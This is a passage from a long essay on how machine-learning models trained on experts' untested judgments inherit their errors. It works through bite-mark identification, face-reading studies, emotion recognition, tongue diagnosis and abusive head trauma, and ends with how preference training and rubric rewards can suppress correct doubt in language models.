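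Over 100 test runs, the network identified the right person between 78% and 86% of the time, or about 82% on average. Guessing among 50 people would be right 2% of the time, so the wax held information about whose teeth had marked it. The labels were also sound, because the researchers knew who had bitten the wax and didn't have to rely on a dentist's opinion.

Wax keeps a clean impression, but skin distorts the distances, angles, ratios and curves that make up all 34 measurements. Bush's team made 23 bites on cadavers with one set of teeth, and no two marks had the same measurements. A network trained on wax could therefore meet every goal its developers set and still be useless on a bruise.

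The network also could choose only among people whose bites were in its training data. If someone else had bitten the wax, it would presumably have picked the volunteer whose bite was the closest match. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how often the method would implicate an innocent person when the real biter is not among the suspects.

Mahasantipiya and colleagues wrote that the wax gave unusually clear marks, that this was not close to real life, and that later studies might need a material more like human skin. They added that people would still have to analyze marks by hand, and that the method "may not be used to identify the crime at this stage". They suggested that it might help to identify the victims of an air crash if the passengers' bite marks had been recorded before they traveled.

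Later reviewers were less careful. Khanagar, Vishwanathaiah and colleagues (2021), in *Application and performance of artificial intelligence technology in forensic odontology*, surveyed research up to June 2020 and listed bite mark identification first among the tasks to which AI "has been widely applied". They added that, according to the studies they reviewed, the models were as accurate and precise as trained examiners. But bite mark examiners have no established accuracy, so matching them would not show that a model is accurate.

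A year later, Mohammad, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) listed the wax study in a table summarizing 28 papers in *Applications of contemporary artificial intelligence technology in forensic odontology*. They reported the 82% but described the marks as coming from a dental cast, so anyone relying on the table would not learn that the volunteers had bitten wax. Mohammad and colleagues counted bite marks among the areas where AI had succeeded, while noting that bite mark analysis lacks a scientific foundation. They also wrote that "the accuracy of human expertise is unquestionable as they are well trained". PCAST had rejected this kind of reasoning six years earlier.

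In March 2025, Samaranayake, Tuygunov and colleagues wrote in *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* that in one study a neural network had made on average 82% correct matches "between bite marks and the perpetrators". They gave no reference for this claim, and their reference list omits the 2011 wax study. The nearest citation before the sentence is to a review of matching the shade of artificial teeth. The wax study is almost certainly the source, perhaps by way of another review, because the type of network and the average both match. Its bite marks came from volunteers, but a dentist who read the sentence could reasonably conclude that somebody had tested the network on real crimes.

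Very little research supports statements like these. *Exploring the Advancements of Forensic Odontology* (Moradpour, Mortazavi and Shiezadeh, 2026) reviews 116 studies of AI in forensic dentistry, found by searching two large databases for work published between 2000 and August 2025. Of these, 54 estimated people's age, 33 estimated their sex, 26 dealt with identifying people or teeth, and two reconstructed faces. Only one, the wax study, was about bite marks. So forensic dentists are not rushing to automate bite mark comparison, and most of the research concerns tasks such as estimating age, where researchers can check the answer against a date of birth.

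Moradpour and colleagues restore some details that the earlier reviews had lost, including the wax, the continuing need for manual analysis and the problem of partial marks. Yet they write that AI and other sciences have "introduced objectivity, accuracy, and automation" to bite mark analysis. They cite a review of determining sex from dental X-rays to support the claim that algorithms have proved useful in automating tasks that include bite mark analysis. For the claim that AI has been a "game-changer" in forensic work, they cite Samaranayake and colleagues, whose paper contains the sentence about perpetrators.

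Radu, Hogea and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Odontology in the Digital Era*, are more cautious. They describe the wrongful convictions and warn that courts may not admit AI methods because researchers have done so little to validate them. But they also suggest that AI may help overcome some of the weaknesses that discredited bite mark evidence, and they list the method's problems as distortion, examiner bias and limited reproducibility. A program could well make comparisons more reproducible and keep a particular examiner's expectations out of them. It is much less clear that it could undo the distortion, since one set of teeth can leave many different marks.

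One sentence is enough to state a claim's limits. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* mentions a deep learning system that reached 97% accuracy on ears, then points out that the researchers tested it on pictures of ears. The marks that ears leave at crime scenes are a different and harder problem.

### Reading character from faces

In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue much more broadly that machine learning is carrying baseless theories back into the scientific literature, which they call "ML-laundered junk science". Their main example is physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the body, especially the face. The Nazi regime embraced physiognomy, which largely fell out of favor when the regime fell.

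Their argument starts from the premise that every inference depends on some theory. Anyone who trains a model to detect criminals from photographs must assume that criminality shows in the face. If the researchers leave that assumption unstated, nobody tests it. When the model scores well on labeled photographs, the researchers treat the score as evidence that the assumption was right. Companies and governments then use the theory to make decisions about people, who are harmed if it is wrong.

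Andrews and colleagues describe several studies that fit this pattern. Wu and Zhang trained models on the identity photographs of Chinese citizens, and the best model was about 90% accurate at identifying people who had been arrested. They described their method as "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers", although the labels depended on police officers' judgments about whom to arrest. Kabir and colleagues reported 89.5% accuracy at sorting faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal", but did not explain how the faces had been labeled. Commercial claims go further, with one tool marketed to defense contractors supposedly predicting whether someone is a bingo player, a pedophile or a terrorist.

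In a later paper, *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) offers an explanation for why such claims persuade people. Many hold a "theory-free ideal", the belief that machine learning is objective because it draws its conclusions straight from data. Andrews replies that no method can learn from examples without starting from some concepts or theory. In forensic work, much of that theory enters through the labels. A dentist who labels a bruise "not excluded" has already assumed that skin records the shape of teeth well enough to compare, and a model trained on the label inherits that assumption without anyone having to state it.

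It would be a mistake to treat all the face-reading studies alike, though.

 

Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on photographs from social media profiles, labeled with each person's self-reported sexual orientation. It was right for 81% of men and 71% of women, outperforming human judges. Self-reports are a fairly good source for this label, and *A Replication Study* (2019) also found that models could predict sexual orientation from facial images. The classifier may therefore be able to predict sexual orientation, even if the uses of such predictions are troubling.

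Wang and Kosinski argued that their results strongly supported a theory that hormone exposure before birth shapes both sexual orientation and the face. But a profile photograph also shows how someone has chosen to dress, pose and style their hair, so a high score can't establish that the signal comes from the bones of the face. *A Replication Study* states that nobody knows how people or machines make these predictions. The successful replication made the prediction more credible but didn't add support for the hormone theory.

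The lie detection study by Tsuchiya and colleagues has a different weakness. The researchers knew which statements were lies because they had told participants when to describe a picture falsely. But they tested only four people, and lying on instruction may look quite different from lying to an employer.

The closest parallel to training on examiners' opinions is an algorithm by Safra and colleagues that rates the trustworthiness of faces in portraits. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy* (2022) argues that even if the algorithm reflects only how trustworthy people look to others, it still systematizes that human bias. Calling the measure "trustworthiness" instead of "perceived trustworthiness" adds to the problem, because it presents the observers' impression as a trait of the person in the portrait. In the same way, "a dentist would not exclude this suspect" can become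 "this suspect is not excluded", which no longer shows that the conclusion is a dentist's opinion.

Andrews and colleagues are therefore most convincing in cases like the "abnormal" faces, where nothing else supports the labels. In cases where the labels are sound, a high score is evidence that a pattern exists, and the dispute is about what causes the pattern and whether it will hold in other settings. The wax study is one of these cases, because its labels were correct and the doubt was about its setting.

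### Whether people defer to a computer

Training a model on untested judgments gives them new authority only if people give a conclusion more weight because a computer produced it. The evidence that they do is mixed. Some of the clearest comes from fingerprint examiners, who use a computer to search large databases for possible matches to a print. The system lists candidates in order of similarity, and the examiner decides whether any of them left the print. The task is hard because the list often includes very similar prints from the wrong people.

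*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled these lists of prints before giving them to examiners. Examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first. Because the order was random, the prints themselves can't explain the difference. The examiners' behavior is a sign of automation bias, in which people let a technology's output replace their own judgment when it should only supplement it.

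In ordinary work, it makes sense for an examiner to look longest at the candidate that the computer ranked highest, and the extra time doesn't mean the answer is wrong. But an examiner who has already seen the ranking should not present the decision as an independent check on the computer. If the model was trained on examiners' labels, the two opinions are not fully independent even when the examiner hasn't seen the ranking. The same paper found, as its title indicates, that bias also affected how people perceived faces and what they decided in simulated facial recognition searches.

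The effect on jurors is less certain. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested whether a bullet comparison algorithm, or demonstrative evidence illustrating the testimony, changed how people saw a firearms expert and the evidence. Participants overwhelmingly gave high ratings for reliability, credibility and scientific quality in every condition, so the study provides no clear evidence that the algorithm made the testimony more persuasive.

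The result doesn't show that algorithms have no effect either, because most answers fell on a few points of the scale, a problem Rogers and Vanderplas call scale compression. If people already give an expert 6.5 out of 7 on average, for example, an algorithm can add at most half a point, however much it impresses them. A better test would use a measure with more room for ratings to rise.

Participants gave high ratings to forensic testimony and seem to have trusted it whether or not an algorithm supported it, so an algorithm may add little authority in front of a jury. It could matter more to people who already doubt the method, such as a judge who has read about wrongful convictions, but that is a guess, because these experiments involved examiners and mock jurors. The evidence is good enough to justify keeping a model's answer from examiners until they have recorded their own, but it doesn't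 support a general claim that people believe any answer that comes from a computer.

### What a model makes easier to test

There is still a good case for using algorithms in forensic work. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes their immediate advantage as providing an empirical foundation for evaluating such evidence, and it discusses how laboratories should introduce them, not whether they should. The alternative to a model is usually an examiner whose accuracy nobody knows, so comparing the model with a perfect test would be unfair.

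A model is easier to test than a person. To test bloodstain analysts, Hicklin and colleagues had to recruit 75 of them to work through scores of photographs. A program could classify the same photographs in minutes and do it again after every update. A simple image classifier, at least, doesn't get tired or perform better because researchers are watching. Researchers can also test it on the same bruise with and without a gap to see whether its answer changes, whereas a dentist would probably remember the first picture.

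This could expose a bad rule that examiners have followed for years without being able to state it. If the output of a model trained on their labels changes whenever a gap appears, researchers have a specific belief to test. They can ask volunteers with complete sets of teeth to bite through cloth and see whether gaps appear anyway.

But a fast program doesn't create cases with known answers. Even if a model correctly classified all 123 patterns of known cause in the bloodstain study, its true error rate on similar patterns could still be as high as 2.4%, by the calculation used earlier for small studies. With 10,000 patterns and no mistakes, the bound would fall to 0.03%, but somebody would have to make the other 9,877 patterns, because rerunning the program on the original 123 would not lower the bound.

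Consistency does not make up for missing accuracy. In a study by Molina and colleagues, listed by Mohammad and colleagues, people used software to measure scanned bite marks from dental casts. Different people's measurements agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.95. Yet even the most useful measurement was only moderately informative, with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These marks also came from casts, without the distortion of living skin.

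Supporters of algorithms are right about models that have done well on many realistic cases where the truth is known. Such a model deserves more trust than an examiner who has never faced such a test, even if nobody can fully explain how the model works. But if the developer has compared the model only with examiners' labels, the critics are right, because the model then gains unearned credibility from the mere possibility of testing it. The wax study is an intermediate case. Its developers tested the model against the truth, but only on wax, so the 82% result is good evidence about wax and almost none about skin.

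The two sides could agree on a next step for bite marks. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* accepts NIST's finding that the field's main premises lack support, and concludes that the only way forward is systematic research with computer-assisted methods. One useful experiment would be to train a model on bite marks in skin, each labeled with the true biter. If the model succeeded on new people and new bites, the critics would have to reconsider. If it failed despite plenty of good data, that would suggest that the marks don't hold enough information for anyone to identify the biter, and dentists could no longer blame the failures on poorly trained colleagues.

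Until somebody has done such work, the reach of software is a reason for caution. A handful of odontologists had worked on most of the disputed bite mark cases that Barsley and colleagues reviewed. A program that had learned the same mistakes could be in use at hundreds of laboratories within weeks. Its developer could also correct every copy at once, while a professional board cannot change all its members' habits that way. But the correction would not reopen cases the program had already helped to decide.

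## The same problem in emotion reading, traditional medicine and child abuse diagnosis

Developers outside forensic science also train models on expert judgments that nobody has properly checked. Emotion-reading software learns from people's opinions about what faces express, and models for Chinese medicine learn from practitioners' readings of patients' tongues. In child abuse medicine, competent doctors disagree about whether the usual way of classifying cases is sound enough for research, let alone for training models.

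### Faces and feelings

Labels for facial emotion usually come from observers, who say which emotion they see, or from the instructions given to people who pose an emotion on request. Either kind of label may differ from what the person felt. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked volunteers to make positive, negative and neutral expressions and ran the program on them. This can show that the program recognizes a deliberate smile, but not that it can detect whether the person is happy. Posed expressions of the same emotion also vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability.

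Some vendors claim to detect emotions from people's faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Microsoft, which advertised software that would detect what a person in a video was feeling. The paper reviews the evidence that faces reveal six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. One meta-analysis it cites, by Durán and Fernández-Dols, combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between the expected expression and the emotion was 0.31, and people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes.

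A scowl could still be good evidence of anger if people seldom scowled when they weren't angry, but Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often they do. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls for 22% of that time. If they also scowl during 1% of the rest of their time, because they are concentrating or confused, a dataset that labeled every scowl "anger" would label 54% of their scowls correctly. If they scowl during 4% of the rest, it would label only 22% correctly.

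The researchers who ran these studies also had trouble establishing what people felt. Barrett and colleagues write that no objective measure reliably identifies an emotion. When people are angry, for instance, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same. Most studies therefore compare faces with what participants report feeling, or with what the researcher assumes a snake or an electric shock makes people feel. Barrett and colleagues point out that scientists often call the resulting agreement "accuracy".

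This also weakens their own case slightly, because errors in the self-reports would make the link between faces and feelings look weaker than it is. But even if half of the variation in self-reports were random error and faces were measured perfectly, the true correlation would be only 0.31/√0.5, or about 0.44. Most of the variation in people's feelings would still be unexplained.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. The team, which included researchers from the emotion-software company Hume AI, thinks earlier studies missed a lot by looking for six stereotyped faces. They showed people 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and collected 45,231 recordings of their faces, along with reports of what they felt. The average expression a video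 produced was a good predictor of the average feeling people reported, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Averaging removes the differences between people, which helps when studying how audiences react to a film. Software that monitors one employee, a use that EU law restricts, can use only that employee's face. After people in a pilot said they had been holding back, Cowen and colleagues told participants to use their faces expressively. This probably made feelings easier to read than they are in daily life. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* adds that, according to Barrett and others, a statistical method used in Cowen's earlier work tends to recover whatever emotion categories the researchers chose in advance.

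The two sides disagree less than it seems. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review, finds general agreement that some expressions accompany some emotions more often than chance, though it describes the relationship as weak and variable. Observers' labels therefore carry some information about feelings, at least on average, but they are a poor basis for telling an individual what he or she feels.

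### Expert ratings of people who don't exist

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses portraits of nonexistent people, made with image generators, who seem to feel emotions such as amusement or longing. The team hired annotators with psychology degrees through the freelancing site Upwork. For the test set, four of these experts rated each of 2,500 portraits on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7.

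The experts' average agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, which overstates it. They also report that their model reached "human-expert-level performance". Since no one in the pictures felt anything, the ratings can only describe how a face looks to other people. They are enough for one of the project's aims, designing an avatar whose expressions users can understand, but they can't establish that the model would recognize a real user's emotions, which is another aim.

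Newer models agree with the experts more than the experts agree with one another. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven general-purpose models on the five emotions where the experts agreed most. Pairs of experts had an agreement score of 0.468. The models' agreement with individual experts averaged 0.553 when the researchers asked them a yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating.

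The models may have outscored individual experts through a lack of personal quirks rather than superhuman insight, as did the formulas that Goldberg fitted to his clinicians. When Hallmen and colleagues compared the average of three experts with the fourth, the score rose to 0.563, and only one of the eleven models beat it. They also state that the ratings capture how observers perceive an expression, "not what anyone felt".

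In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) directly tested how much the difference matters for speech. They trained models on outside listeners' ratings of podcast clips, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On how calm or excited the speaker was, their audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.

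The results were better for whether the feeling was positive or negative, at about 0.3. When speakers were talking about something very important to them, one language model reached 0.8. Scores were also higher on a second dataset, of acted conversations, but those speakers had rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves. They were partly observers of their own behavior, so their answers may be closer to an observer's.

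### Reading the tongue

A practitioner of Chinese medicine looks at the color, shape and coating of the tongue, asks about symptoms, feels the pulse and assigns the patient a "pattern", such as yin deficiency. The practitioner then uses the pattern to choose herbs or acupuncture points. In the traditional scheme, the tip of the tongue corresponds to the heart and lungs, the middle to the spleen and stomach, and the root to the kidneys.

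The labels in a tongue dataset can therefore include both descriptions of the picture, such as "yellow coating", which a calibrated camera could check, and claims about the patient's body, such as "yin deficiency".

Practitioners agree fairly well on descriptions, though some are harder than others. In *Interobserver Reliability of Tongue Diagnosis Using Traditional Korean Medicine for Stroke Patients*, raters gave the same answer about whether the coating was moist 70% of the time. Because of how often each rater said "moist", they would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

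κ = (70 − 58) / (100 − 58) ≈ 0.29

Agreement on yellow tongue coating had a kappa of 0.69. Lo, Cheng and colleagues had ten physicians examine fifteen patients' tongues and found agreement of 0.73 on a similar scale (*Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners*, 2011).

Agreement on patterns is less dependable. In *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes* (Grant, Schnyer and colleagues, 2013), two practitioners using a validated diagnostic instrument chose the same main pattern for 70% of 27 people, a kappa of 0.56. *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription* reported a harder test, in which six clinicians, five of them postgraduate professors, diagnosed simulated patients from a list of 73 patterns. Their agreement was slight, and most were no better than chance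 at naming the correct pattern, although they did better at naming the affected organs. The theory itself defines the correct pattern for a simulated patient, so the study measured how well the six clinicians applied the theory, not whether it is true of real patients.

Developers have handled disagreement between practitioners in different ways. For *OmniTongue* (2026), a set of 1,351 images, two senior physicians labeled 16 features and a third settled their disagreements. For *TongueNet*, three experts labeled where the disease was and what it was like, and the developers discarded every image on which the experts differed so that errors would not affect the model.

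Discarding disputed cases removes difficult cases as well as errors. In the invented hard-case profession, keeping only the cases on which three examiners agree would cut wrong labels from 11% to about 1%, but in the taught-rule profession it would cut them only to 8%. In the hard-case profession, difficult cases would also fall from a fifth of the collection to less than a tenth. If the developer filters the test images the same way, the score will mostly measure performance on easy cases.

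The labels in *Visceral condition assessment through digital tongue image analysis* have a different weakness. Three practitioners agreed on a diagnosis for each of 4,645 people after reading their medical records, interviewing them and examining them in person, which is more careful than glancing at a photograph. But the practitioners also saw each person's tongue, and their diagnostic method uses tongue signs. A model trained on the photographs could therefore score well by learning how the tongue influenced the diagnosis, even if tongues revealed nothing about internal organs.

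General-purpose language models already do extremely well by the standards of traditional Chinese medicine practitioners. In *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, a 2026 study, experts graded models' answers to 223 tongue diagnosis cases, giving each a score out of 9. Doubao-1.5-Pro averaged 8.99, and even the low-scoring GLM-4-Plus got 7.62. This is close to the right test for a tutor, since students have to learn what their teachers will accept, but it is not evidence that the models can detect disease from a tongue.

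Practitioners can reasonably object to much of this. They can argue that a pattern is a guide to treatment, so the proper test is whether patients treated according to their pattern get better, not whether patterns match the diseases of Western medicine. Many useful diagnoses began as groupings of patients who responded to the same remedy.

The argument is sound, but it requires a trial that separates the effect of matching treatment to pattern from other causes of improvement. Patients might improve because of the herbs, the attention or the passage of time, whatever their pattern. Researchers would need to randomly assign patients to the treatment for their own pattern or for a different one, without telling the patients or the people who assess them which they received. If both groups did equally well, the pattern label would have added nothing. The slight agreement on acupuncture points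 in the simulated cases is a reason for caution, because practitioners who choose different points for the same patient can't all be choosing the best ones, unless the choice makes little difference.

Some of the claims can also be checked with ordinary medical tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based automated tongue analysis system for assisted Chinese medicine diagnosis*, describe their system as a foundation for later comparison with endoscopy, in which a doctor looks directly at the stomach. That comparison could give developers labels that don't depend on anyone's reading of the tongue.

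### Injured infants

When an infant arrives at a hospital with bleeding around the brain, doctors must decide whether someone hurt the child. If they miss abuse, the child may go home to be hurt again, and if they diagnose it wrongly, they may break up an innocent family.

Much of the dispute concerns three findings known as the triad: bleeding between the brain and its outer membrane (subdural hematoma), bleeding in the retina, and signs of disturbed brain function such as seizures. In 1971 the neurosurgeon Norman Guthkelch suggested that violent shaking could cause subdural bleeding without outward injury. Doctors came to treat the triad as strong evidence of shaking. Many now use the broader term "abusive head trauma", which also covers blows to the head.

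Critics say that much of the supporting research is circular. Suppose retinal bleeding had nothing to do with shaking and occurred in half of shaken infants and half of other infants. If doctors classified every infant with retinal bleeding as abused, and no others, a researcher who relied on their classification would find bleeding in 100% of the "abused" infants and none of the rest, so a worthless sign would look perfect. Real doctors use much more than one sign, which would make the distortion smaller, but its size is hard to know without cases classified in another way.

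*Traumatic shaking* (2016), a systematic review by SBU, the Swedish government agency that evaluates methods in health and social care, tried to avoid circular reasoning by accepting only cases of shaking that someone had witnessed or confessed to. It screened 3,773 abstracts and included 30 studies, rating two as moderate quality and none as high.

The review found limited evidence that the triad can be associated with shaking, and insufficient evidence to judge how accurately the triad identifies it. People often merge these two conclusions. SBU stressed that "limited" does not mean a complete lack of support.

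One of the two better studies, by Vinchon and colleagues in France, found retinal bleeding in 84% of infants in confessed abuse cases and 17% of those in witnessed accidents. Circularity doesn't explain this large difference. However, some of the abusers confessed to beating, and the infants in the accident group were older. The study also compared abuse with accidents such as car crashes and falls, so it can't settle the critics' main worry, which is that illness or a difficult birth can produce the same signs.

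Confessions are also imperfect labels. According to *Is external hydrocephalus a possible differential diagnosis when child abuse is suspected?*, the confessions in the two French studies came weeks to months after the diagnosis, during police or court investigations. If investigators tell a suspect that the bleeding proves shaking, the suspect may confess because of the bleeding, and the confession would then depend partly on the sign it is supposed to test.

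In *Throwing the baby out with the bath water* (2017), Saunders, Raissaki and other pediatric specialists objected strongly that the Swedish review tested a method nobody uses. They say that doctors diagnose abuse, not shaking, and consider fractures, burns, earlier injuries, interviews and tests for disease along with the triad. They also object that requiring a witness or a detailed confession excluded most of the useful literature, since abusers seldom act in front of witnesses and often play down what they did. One of the specialists, Catherine Adamsbaum, had led the other study that SBU rated as moderate.

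Professional bodies have taken a similar view. *Shaken Baby Syndrome/Abusive Head Injury*, which criticizes them, reports that in 2015 the American Academy of Ophthalmology said doctors could confidently diagnose abuse from certain severe retinal injuries if they found no other explanation. It also describes a 2018 consensus statement that denied there was any real medical controversy but advised doctors to rule out diseases that can look like abuse.

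In *Pouring out the dirty bathwater*, Lynøe, Rosén and colleagues (2017) defended the impartiality of the review they had helped to write. A later exchange, *Agreements and disagreements regarding "shaken baby syndrome"*, repeats the charge of circularity and argues that clinical experience can't resolve the matter, because clinicians never learn what actually caused the findings. Kahneman and Klein thought people couldn't acquire skilled intuition without such feedback.

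Both sides accept that the triad alone doesn't prove abuse, but they disagree about whether the rest of the investigation removes the circularity. A healing rib fracture or a burn is evidence from outside the triad, so Saunders and colleagues have a good point in cases with such injuries. Their argument is weaker when the other evidence is the caregiver's story. SBU found that child protection teams may distrust a parent who says the child fell from a low height, because they don't regard that as an acceptable explanation for the injuries. The belief being tested then affects the label, because it influences whether the team thinks the parent is honest.

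Critics also cite a study of 36 infants whose shaking was witnessed, or was admitted when they reached the hospital. Only two had the typical triad. This suggests that many shaken infants don't develop the triad, but it could still be strong evidence of shaking if it is much rarer in infants who weren't shaken. The study may also overrepresent milder shaking, if people are more likely to witness or admit to it. The web page for SBU's *Traumatic shaking* now carries a warning that the state of knowledge may have changed since publication, and the debate continues in *Spread of "triad diagnostics" in suspected Shaken Baby Syndrome*, from January 2026.

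### Models for suspected abuse

This dispute can affect a model through its training labels. In *A natural language processing and deep learning approach to identify child abuse*, researchers trained models on notes about injured children, using only what staff had written before referring a child to abuse specialists. The best model had an average accuracy of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.93. The study covers physical abuse in general. Restricting the notes was sensible because it kept the model from copying the specialists' written conclusions.

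It would not remove circularity from the labels, though. If specialists classify cases partly by a sign that appears in the earlier notes, a model can learn their rule from those notes. How much this matters depends on the use. The researchers propose using the model to decide which children a specialist should see, and the specialist can still correct a mistaken referral. In court, the same output might look like independent support for the specialist's opinion.

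*Development of a Deep Learning Model for Retinal Hemorrhage Detection* (Gunturkun, Bakir-Batu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looks for retinal bleeding on head scans, where radiologists often can't see it. Bleeding is easier to verify than abuse because a doctor can examine the eye. All 301 children in the study had been classified as having abusive head trauma, so the model could not learn what separates abused children from others. Detecting the bleeding accurately doesn't help settle whether it points to abuse, which remains disputed.

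*Guidance for a clinical and forensic diagnosis of pediatric abusive head trauma*, a 2026 review, calls AI promising for distinguishing accidental from non-accidental trauma. That may prove right, but to judge such a result, readers would need to know how many of the "non-accidental" labels came from witnesses, video or detailed confessions, and how many came from a team's interpretation of the signs.

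### How hard the truth is to get

Of the three fields, Chinese medicine has the most room for experiments. Researchers can assign treatments at random and compare the tongue's appearance with endoscopy results, and if they don't, the reason is cost or lack of interest. They may find that some diagnostic patterns don't correspond to anything, in which case those patterns never had correct labels.

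Emotion researchers can easily get an imperfect measure of what people feel by asking them. Cowen and colleagues collected their 45,231 recordings from about 1,400 participants. Self-reports have errors, and no better measure exists to correct them, but a developer who sells software for reading feelings has little excuse for testing it only against observers' judgments.

In cases of suspected abuse, something definite happened to the child, but often only one adult knows what. Researchers cannot test the diagnosis by experiment. Vinchon's study found 45 confessed cases in nearly eight years in a region of about four million people. At that rate, collecting 1,000 in the same time would take a population of about 90 million, and some of the confessions would be false. SBU and Saunders and colleagues disagree on most other points, but both want an international register of thoroughly documented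 cases.

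## Language models taught and graded by professionals

Unlike a bite mark classifier, a general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, can learn a profession's untested beliefs without anyone deciding to build a tool for that task and collect labels for it. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then pays people to write good answers, compare the model's answers, or list what an answer should contain. For specialist subjects, these people are often members of the profession.

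Suppose a user describes a fine spray of bloodstains on a man's sleeve and asks whether it shows that he was nearby when somebody struck or shot his friend. The man says the injured friend coughed on him. Suppose also that the manuals teach that a fine spray means a blow or a gunshot. This rule is invented, but the mistake is realistic. Most analysts in Hicklin's study failed to rule out an impact pattern when the blood had come from a cough. A sound answer would be that a cough can leave a similar spray, so the stains alone don't show whether the man was nearby when his friend was injured.

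### Manuals and written answers

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in its training text. If three quarters of the passages about fine sprays attribute them to a blow or a gunshot, the model will tend to do so about three quarters of the time, just as a classifier learns the proportions of its labels. A court opinion that quotes an analyst adds another passage supporting the rule, although the court did not test it. Journal articles can also repeat untested claims. In a review of forensic dentistry that is free to read online, Mohammad and colleagues repeat the principle that "no two mouths are alike" and write that the uniqueness of teeth lets dentists make appropriate decisions about bite marks.

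Lin and colleagues raised an early version of the problem in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that tests whether models repeat human falsehoods. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to test whether models could tell true answers from false ones. Even with a carefully designed prompt, pretrained models were often no better than guessing. But a test like TruthfulQA needs correct answers to score against, so it can include falsehoods that somebody has already exposed but not, for example, a rule for interpreting bloodstains that nobody has checked.

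After pretraining, the developer might hire bloodstain analysts to write answers for the model to imitate. An analyst who believes the rule will write that the spray indicates a blow or a gunshot. The pretraining text also included articles that disputed the rule, but the analyst's answer leaves them out.

### Ratings favor the majority

The developer may also show analysts two answers and ask which is better. A common method gives each answer a reward r, chosen so that the difference between two rewards predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other:

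share who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80% of analysts prefer the answer that states the rule, its reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behavior. The best possible solution is

odds after = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = odds before × 4^(1/β)

If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand and β is 0.5, training makes the odds 16 to 1 in favor of the rule, so the model states it 94% of the time. With a weaker penalty, a β of 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. A model that imitated the analysts in proportion would still express the doubt in a fifth of its answers. Preference training almost eliminates the doubt, which is useful when the minority is making scattered mistakes, but here the minority is right.

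Raters can also reward the wrong qualities. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

### A rubric that penalizes doubt

Training can require far more ratings than experts have time to give. Many developers therefore ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a second model apply it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

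reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. "Pitfall" criteria, which describe something the answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9. An analyst who believed the rule might write this rubric for the question about the sleeve:

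| Criterion | Weight | Answer that states the rule | Answer that states the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: attributes the spray to a blow or gunshot | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Pitfall: avoids suggesting causes that the pattern does not support | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Important: discusses the size and spread of the stains | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Optional: recommends a test to confirm that the stains are blood | 0.3 | Met | Met |
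| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The analyst would probably see the pitfall criterion as protection against misinformation. It lowers the correct answer's score almost as much as the essential criterion does.

Gunjal and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a question, then scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers state the rule and two state the doubt, the six score +0.58 each and the two score −1.73 each. The scores would be the same if the rubric had deducted only 1% from the doubtful answers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference in reward. If all eight answers state the rule and earn the same reward, the question has no effect on training, so the rubric can't restore a doubt that no longer appears in the model's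 answers.

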